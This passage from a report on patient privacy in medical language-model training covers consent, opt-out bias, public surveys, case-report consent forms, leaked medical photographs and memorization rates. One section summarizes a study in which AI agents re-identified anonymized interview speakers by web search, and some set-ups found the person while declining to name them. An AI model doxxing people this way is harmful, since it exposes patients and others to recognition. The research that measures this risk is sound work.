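A patient who read such a form might conclude mainly that the experts don't know. The family practice study, for example, tested too few people to show how often the model would wrongly attribute HIV to a patient. It is hard to give informed consent to a risk of unknown size. But the uncertainty is just as much a problem for a waiver, because the board has to find that the risk is minimal. If the developer trains with patient-level differential privacy, or keeps the model inside a secure environment, both the patient and the board have something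 definite to judge.

Another option is to train only on donated notes. In *Understanding Views Around the Creation of a Consented, Donated Databank*, Fitzpatrick, Dobson and colleagues (2023) held focus groups on a collection of clinical text that patients would donate for developing language software. Such a collection would settle the question of permission, but it would probably be far smaller than a hospital's archive and leave out patients unwilling to donate.

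### Who is missing when patients must agree

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies that asked people for permission to reuse their health records. On average, 84% agreed under opt-in, where patients have to say yes. In the one study that used only an opt-out, 96.8% stayed in.

One study tried both methods, asking Australian mothers whether researchers could link their children's vaccination and hospital records. Under opt-in, 21% agreed, while 95.6% stayed in under opt-out. Most of the gap probably consists of parents who never replied, since they count as refusing under opt-in and as agreeing under opt-out. Neither figure shows much about what those parents wanted.

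The people who agreed under opt-in were more often men, and had more education, higher incomes and higher social status. A model trained only on their records would learn from fewer poor patients and might work less well for them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the studies differed widely in whom they asked and how.

*LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* argues that researchers often overstate this bias and can correct it with standard statistics. The usual correction gives more weight to records from underrepresented groups. This works for known characteristics such as age or income, but not when patients refuse because of something in their notes, as Anna Brandt might, because the patients who remain in the data can't represent them. In language model training, weighting a record more heavily is also much like duplicating it, so the correction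 would probably make the model memorize more about the few low-income patients who agreed.

Opt-outs change the data less. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) argues that they have had no material effect on English research. It notes that the national cancer registry predicted that opt-outs would ruin it but survived, and that the opt-out rate is roughly the same in rich and poor areas. medConfidential campaigns for patients to have this choice, and a lack of published harm doesn't prove there was none. Still, the claim is plausible for common conditions, since losing 5% of 57 million people leaves 54 million. But for a disease with 40 patients in the country, the same rate would remove two, possibly the two most worried about being recognized.

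### What patients say

Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, the most recent survey to ask directly about reusing records for AI, polled 1,279 UK adults in May 2026. It found that 35% supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools, compared with 45% for research and 43% for planning services. About half supported NHS partnerships with universities, and 35% supported partnerships with technology companies. When asked about their own data, 89% were comfortable with some use, but 49% said it depended on the situation.

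Support was much higher in an earlier survey that asked a more specific question. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,518 UK adults in November 2022 on whether they supported the use of their de-identified health data "in the development of AI technologies to diagnose and manage cancer". For public bodies such as universities, 84% agreed, and for commercial research organizations 57% did. Most of the difference from 35% probably comes from the wording, which promised de-identification and named a disease that people fear. Hospitals that train a general model can't honestly ask such a specific question.

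People trust companies less in every survey that covers them. In *Health data sharing in Germany*, 43% of respondents would share their data with public research institutions and 29% with private ones, while 66% would refuse to share it with technology companies. The question was about research in general, not AI. The eight UK focus groups in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, however, accepted sharing data with companies if patients clearly benefited. They also doubted that anonymization works for people with rare conditions, and the tests on scrubbed notes support that doubt.

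People who have time to discuss the matter tend to prefer an opt-out to an opt-in. For NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025), a research agency held 18 hours of workshops with 106 people, interviewed 72 people from groups that researchers seldom reach, and surveyed 2,006 others. The workshops covered all secondary uses of health data, not just AI training. Participants wanted to keep the right to opt out of research, but 77% would drop it when data is used to plan NHS services. About a quarter saw a strong argument for allowing no opt-out, as part of a "social contract" with a free health service.

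The 72 were more cautious. Many transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse insisted on a choice no matter how secure the data were, because they feared misuse or disapproved of some uses. A majority vote would not reflect these concerns, and exposure could be most dangerous for these patients.

medConfidential dismisses parts of the government's public engagement in 2024 and 2025 as little better than "push polls", which are designed to steer the answers. It cites other polling in which nearly half of people said they would opt out once they heard a neutral description of the current rules. In NHS England's workshops, by contrast, people usually became more comfortable as they learned more. What people learn, and from whom, seems to matter as much as how much they learn.

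Smaller studies had similar results. A citizens' jury described by Ford and colleagues supported sharing clinical free text for research, but wanted the public to be told how it is used and patients to have a say in ethics decisions. In *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, participants accepted an opt-out for training AI on de-identified records if people had a fair chance to use it. Most of them had been affected by stroke or knew someone who had, so they may be more willing to accept this than the general public. Some contributors in *Data, dialogue, and design* would accept less anonymization of cancer notes if they trusted the researchers.

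Several large surveys are about AI in a patient's own care. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% of whom said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them if they use AI in their care. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covers 13,806 patients in 43 countries, 57.6% of whom viewed AI in health care positively. Neither figure shows whether patients accept training on their records, because a patient could welcome an AI reading of a scan and still object to a company training on that scan.

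### The rise in English opt-outs

In 2023, NHS England gave the American company Palantir a £330 million contract to build the Federated Data Platform, which connects hospital data for planning and running services, not for training foundation models. Palantir also works for the US military and immigration authorities, and the British Medical Association and Amnesty International have criticized the contract.

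The dispute has nevertheless affected data that researchers use. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter of 21 August from James Frith, the minister for health innovation, to the chair of the House of Commons health committee. About 20,000 people opted out when the government announced the platform, and another 60,000 in the four months before the letter. Frith blamed the recent rise on media interest rather than anything the program had done, but he was "concerned about mistrust of Palantir" and its effect on people's willingness to share data.

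Most of these people probably did not get what they wanted. The national opt-out does not currently apply to the platform's products, according to a minister's written answer published by UK Parliament (2026). If someone opts out because of Palantir, their records therefore stay in Palantir's system but are left out of much of the data available for medical research.

Many people also seem to have used the wrong opt-out in 2021, during the dispute over the GP data plan. Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* reports about 107,000 opt-outs that May and nearly 1.3 million in June. medConfidential found that the rate for the national opt-out, which the NHS had publicized, more than doubled, while the rate for the separate GP opt-out, which would have kept GP records out of the scheme, rose by only about a quarter.

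Frith's letter puts the national opt-out rate before the 2021 scheme at under 1%. That looks too low, because 1.6 million people, between 2% and 3% of the population, had already opted out by July 2018.

The 2026 rise is small by comparison, at about 0.1% of the population on top of the 5.62% who had opted out by the end of May. Polls suggested far more people would opt out. In a survey by YouGov and Foxglove (2023), a campaign group that opposes the platform, 48% of adults in England who hadn't opted out said they were likely to if a private company ran it. That would be more than 20 million people, about 250 times the two increases in Frith's letter combined.

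People evidently say they will opt out much more often than they do, and many think they already have. In Understanding Patient Data's survey, 27% believed they had opted out. The true figure would be at most about 9%, assuming nobody had registered both opt-outs, so roughly two-thirds of them were probably mistaken. Understanding Patient Data found these respondents more supportive than average of using data for digital tools and concluded that opting out reflects "informed caution". Since most of them had probably not opted out, that finding is weak evidence about people who have.

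The mistaken belief is a risk for researchers because, if a new scandal leads people to check their status, several million could discover that they never opted out and then do so. Of the 33% in the same survey who recalled news about Palantir, 41% said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out.

Participants in NHS England's workshops asked for a single place to choose how their data is used, where they could refuse some uses and allow others. People could then refuse a company their data and still share it for medical research. For now, those who object to the NHS data platform have to use other means, such as data protection law. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people had filed objections under that law by the end of September 2026, and that NHS England said it would respond.

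## Published case reports and biomedical papers

Most biomedical papers give results for groups of patients and expose nobody, but a case report describes one patient, often with a rare disease, and may include photographs. Anyone can read a published case report, so a developer who trains on one cannot keep its text from outsiders by removing identifiers or using a secure environment.

Suppose Anna Brandt's doctor wrote up her case. The report might describe a 34-year-old school bus driver with hereditary angioedema whose attacks began to occur every month after she started drinking again. It would leave out her name and village but print the doctor's name and hospital.

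Case reports are expected to be both detailed and anonymous. In *Writing a Case Report or Case Series*, Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman (2026), editors of the journal *Clinical Case Reports*, tell authors to give actual vital signs instead of calling them "unremarkable", and to include family and psychosocial history where it helps readers. Their checklist, adapted from the CARE guidelines on what a case report should contain, also requires full anonymization. They warn that age, job, place, family and an unusual illness can together identify the patient.

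Authors can often leave such details out. According to *Adherence with reporting of ethical standards in COVID-19 human studies*, 37% of the case studies found in an April search gave a patient's age, gender and travel history together, and by November the share was 4%.

### Collections built from the literature

PubMed holds abstracts, and PubMed Central (PMC) holds full papers. PMC-LLaMA's developers trained it on 4.8 million of those papers, about as many as Meditron's developers used.

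Other collections consist of patient summaries taken from case reports. PMC-Patients has about 167,000 summaries from more than 100,000 reports, according to *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a test of how medical question-answering systems leak private details. The test uses these summaries instead of hospital records partly to avoid legal barriers such as HIPAA. Collections before PMC-Patients had at most several thousand summaries. *PMC-Patients* (2022) also records how patients relate to one another.

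*Building Models of Neurological Language* (2025) used reports from *BMJ Case Reports* and the *Journal of Medical Case Reports* as pretraining data because they describe illnesses that differ from textbook descriptions. The unusual cases are therefore the most useful for training, but the patients in them are also the easiest to recognize.

Training sets also include photographs of patients. In *MedPMC*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 million captioned medical images from PMC, including photographs of skin and surgery, trained an image model on them and released the collection. *GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) describes 10,980 portraits of 8,346 people with rare genetic disorders, offered as training data for software that suggests a diagnosis from a face. Some of the patients come from 2,224 scientific publications.

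### What a patient agrees to

Most medical journals look to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) for guidance. ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants* directs authors to get written consent if there is any doubt that a patient will stay anonymous. The patient must see the manuscript, and authors should explain that identifying material may appear on the internet. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) adds that patients should know the possible consequences of publication.

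*Patient consent and confidentiality*, a policy from the British publisher BMJ, requires a signed consent form for every report about a living patient in BMJ's case report journal. The publisher's other journals may publish without one if the authors can't trace the patient and can make the report sufficiently anonymous.

Someone who signs BMJ's *Patient consent form* (2019) accepts that "complete anonymity cannot be guaranteed" and that a relative or a former carer may recognize them. According to the form, most readers are health professionals, but students, academics and journalists also see the articles. BMJ or other publishers may reuse the article in other "publications and products", in any format, now or later. The patient can withdraw consent until the article goes to press.

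The form doesn't mention AI. A publisher that sold a chatbot trained on its own journals could argue that the chatbot is one of those "products". But a technology company that collects the same articles may not count as a publisher, and a trained model may not count as a reuse of the articles.

The patient's consent to publication arguably covers training anyway. Patients agree to publication so that doctors can learn from their illness. *The case for consent*, a primer from the publisher Elsevier, quotes a journal editor who calls this "the gift of their unique experience to science". A medical model may serve the same purpose. Patients who have accepted that any journalist may read the article have also already given up most control over it.

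One objection to treating consent to publication as consent to training is that consent for one purpose doesn't transfer to another. *Health sciences librarians' awareness and incorporation of informed consent standards* (McClung, Stark and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about photographs. A stronger objection is that patients accepted a different risk. BMJ's form describes recognition by someone who already knows the patient, whereas a model might match a case to a patient its user has never met. On balance, the usual forms neither clearly permit training nor rule it out.

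McClung and colleagues cite a 2022 review of identifiable photographs in scientific articles, which rated clinicians' handling of consent as improper in 95% of the studies it covered. In the focus groups for *Publishing Identifiable Patient Photographs in the Digital Age*, most doctors thought patients were unlikely to find or understand academic papers, and some believed consent was optional.

### Rules written since 2024

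Editors have addressed AI mainly as a tool for producing papers. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in publishing to its recommendations, with parts on use by authors, use by reviewers and the editor's role. *The IMAGE Statement*, a proposed extension of the CARE guidelines to clinical images, asks authors to disclose any AI they used to analyze or enhance a picture. Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman (August 2026) want patients to know that anyone in the world may be able to read a report, but they don't discuss AI training.

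McClung and colleagues pass on a recommendation that consent for medical image collections should explicitly mention AI development if developers will use the images for it. According to *GestaltGAN*, under the GestaltMatcher Database's rules, every newly added patient agreed to machine learning. The same sentence mentions "previously published images" separately and does not say that those patients agreed. The database therefore seems to include two groups of patients with the same kinds of disorder, only one of which is known to have been asked.

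### A license is not consent

Kim and colleagues started with 6.1 million open-access articles and kept the 5.1 million whose licenses allow reuse and redistribution. Of these, 3.9 million carry a CC BY license, which lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its authors. They dropped about 600,000 articles whose licenses forbid sharing altered versions, and another 400,000 without a standard license code. The next five steps sorted and split the images and captions, and none of them addressed patient consent.

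Filtering articles by license is a sound way to respect copyright, but it doesn't protect patients. The copyright holder, usually the author or publisher, grants the license without the patient's involvement, and CC BY 4.0 explicitly does not license privacy rights. The filter excludes an article with a valid consent form if its license forbids altered versions, but keeps a CC BY article whose patient never consented.

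In Europe, a published report about an identifiable living patient is still personal health data, so the GDPR restricts its use. One exception covers data that patients have clearly made public themselves, but it is doubtful whether signing a consent form for a doctor's article counts. In the United States, HIPAA generally doesn't apply to a company that collects published papers.

Some publishers mention the license in the consent form. Scione's *Patient Consent Form for Articles Containing Patient Details and/or Images* names CC BY 4.0 and explains that people can reuse the paper, including its pictures, "without limitation". This wording comes closer to covering training than BMJ's form does, although few patients reading it would think of AI. Scione's form also says that signing doesn't remove a patient's statutory right to privacy.

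Ethics review can also depend on whether the text is public. For *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a Japanese team used hospital records and case report abstracts from medical meetings. An ethics committee reviewed the use of the hospital records. The team held that the abstracts needed no further review because they were already on the web and contained no personal information. Short meeting abstracts may contain no personal information, but some full case reports do.

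### The LAION photographs

In September 2022, a Californian artist known as Lapine found two photographs of herself in LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to web images and their captions, used to train image generators. She found them by searching for her face on Have I Been Trained, a site that lets people check what is in the collection. A doctor had taken the pictures in 2013, after procedures to treat a rare genetic disorder, dyskeratosis congenita, according to Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset*.

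Lapine had signed a form at the time that explicitly refused permission to share the images anywhere, according to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022). She wrote that she had signed it "for my doctor- not for a dataset". The doctor died in 2018, and she assumes someone then stole the pictures and put them online, though nobody has confirmed this. Common Crawl, a project that copies much of the public web, collected them, and LAION built its dataset from Common Crawl's data (The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*).

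This case shows how a record of consent can become separated from an image. The refusal was on a form in the doctor's records but not in the image file, so the software that gathered the photographs could detect only that they were on a public page. Because the photographs came from a medical file, not a journal, the case doesn't show that published images lack consent.

Lapine also had little prospect of getting the photographs removed. The Decoder reports that LAION acted on removal requests only when an image was linked to identifying data such as a name, address or telephone number. That rule helps patients least when their pictures appear without a name, as medical photographs normally do.

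### How much of the literature models repeat

The Yale team led by Li also ran its 30-token test, with 50-token prompts, on each kind of literature in Meditron's training data. The table compares the results with those for Llama 2, Meditron's base model.

| Training text | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Meditron (7 billion) | Meditron (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full papers | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.41% |
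| Abstracts | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.59% |
| Clinical guidelines | 1.23% | 10.48% | 21.78% |

Continued pretraining on full papers raised the smaller model's rate by only 7 papers in 10,000. It made no difference for abstracts, and Li and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 had already trained on them. If so, the comparison understates what the models learned from abstracts, but the rates are low either way.

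The most likely reason for the gap between papers and guidelines is repetition, since most sentences in a research paper appear only once. A disclaimer from a single medical reference site, WikiDoc, made up 48% of the guideline passages the Yale team read. The disclaimer doesn't explain the whole gap, because Meditron matched 50 tokens for 8.85% of guidelines, and leaving out 48% of those matches still gives about 4.6%, roughly 40 times the 0.11% for full papers. But the remaining text probably repeats standard wording too, since WikiDoc's drug pages draw on the official package inserts, according to the disclaimer.

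These rates are weak evidence about case reports, because the 100,000 or so reports behind PMC-Patients would make up only about 2% of Meditron's 4.9 million papers, and even a high rate among them would hardly move the average. The test also prompts the model with the opening of a paper, while the patient's story usually comes later. In the guidelines, most matches came within the first 100 tokens of the model's output. Li and colleagues did not try to extract anything about a chosen patient. A famous case is also more exposed than an ordinary one, because review articles and textbooks retell it, which gives the model more copies to learn from.

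A model poses a greater privacy risk by helping people find a published case report or identify the patient than by reproducing the report's text, which anyone can already read.

### Finding and naming the patient

Case reports used to be hard to find, which protected the patients in them. Few people outside medicine saw the journals, and finding one case among thousands took a librarian. *Integrating knowledge from case reports* (2026) describes CRFinder, which organizes 52,949 freely licensed reports by disease, symptom and part of the body. McClung and colleagues cite a study in which Google Images was nearly three times as likely to show a medical picture from a free article as one from behind a paywall. Anna Brandt's neighbor might be able to find her case by asking a chatbot about a bus driver with swelling attacks, without knowing the name of her disease.

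Linking a case to a name is harder, but journalists have done it with less text than a case report contains. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a Canadian broadcaster obtained the government's database of adverse drug reactions and matched one record to the published obituary of a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a drug. The broadcaster contacted her family and reported her death in a story about the drug's side effects.

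Software can now do much of this searching. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether fifteen model set-ups could identify the speakers in anonymized interview transcripts. Without searching the web, models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. When a search brought up the right person, the models recognized them more than 88% of the time. Masking names and other specific terms didn't help much, since at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of a sample of transcripts.

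Telling the models to respect privacy changed their answers more than their search results. Some set-ups never named anyone, but their searches had found the right person for as many as 62% of transcripts, so anyone who can see the search results can complete the identification.

The rates for case reports may well be lower, because an interview covers someone's work and opinions, which are more likely to be online than a patient's diagnosis. Patients with an unusual job, a public accident or an obituary are more like the people in the test, as are patients whose condition few clinicians treat. McClung and colleagues point out that the authors' names on a paper can help identify intersex and transgender patients because so few clinicians treat them.

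Leaving case reports out of training would do little about this, because a model with web access can still read them. It would also remove some of the best text on rare diseases. Careful editing before publication protects patients from both human readers and models. BMJ's *Consent for publication* (2021) treats any group of fewer than five people as identifiable, which would make it hard to print Anna Brandt's job and disease together. It also states that nobody can guarantee anonymity, partly because of social media.

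### After an article is withdrawn

A journal can remove a report if it learns that the patient never agreed to publication, but every collection that copied the report has to remove it separately. A summary in PMC-Patients, an image in the MedPMC collection, or a copy that a researcher has already downloaded could remain after the article is removed.

A trained model is even harder to correct. After the Yale team fine-tuned Meditron on medical questions, the model still reproduced 59% to 78% of the abstract passages it had reproduced before, depending on prompt length. To honor a withdrawal, a developer can check the corpus against journals' lists of retracted articles before training the next version.
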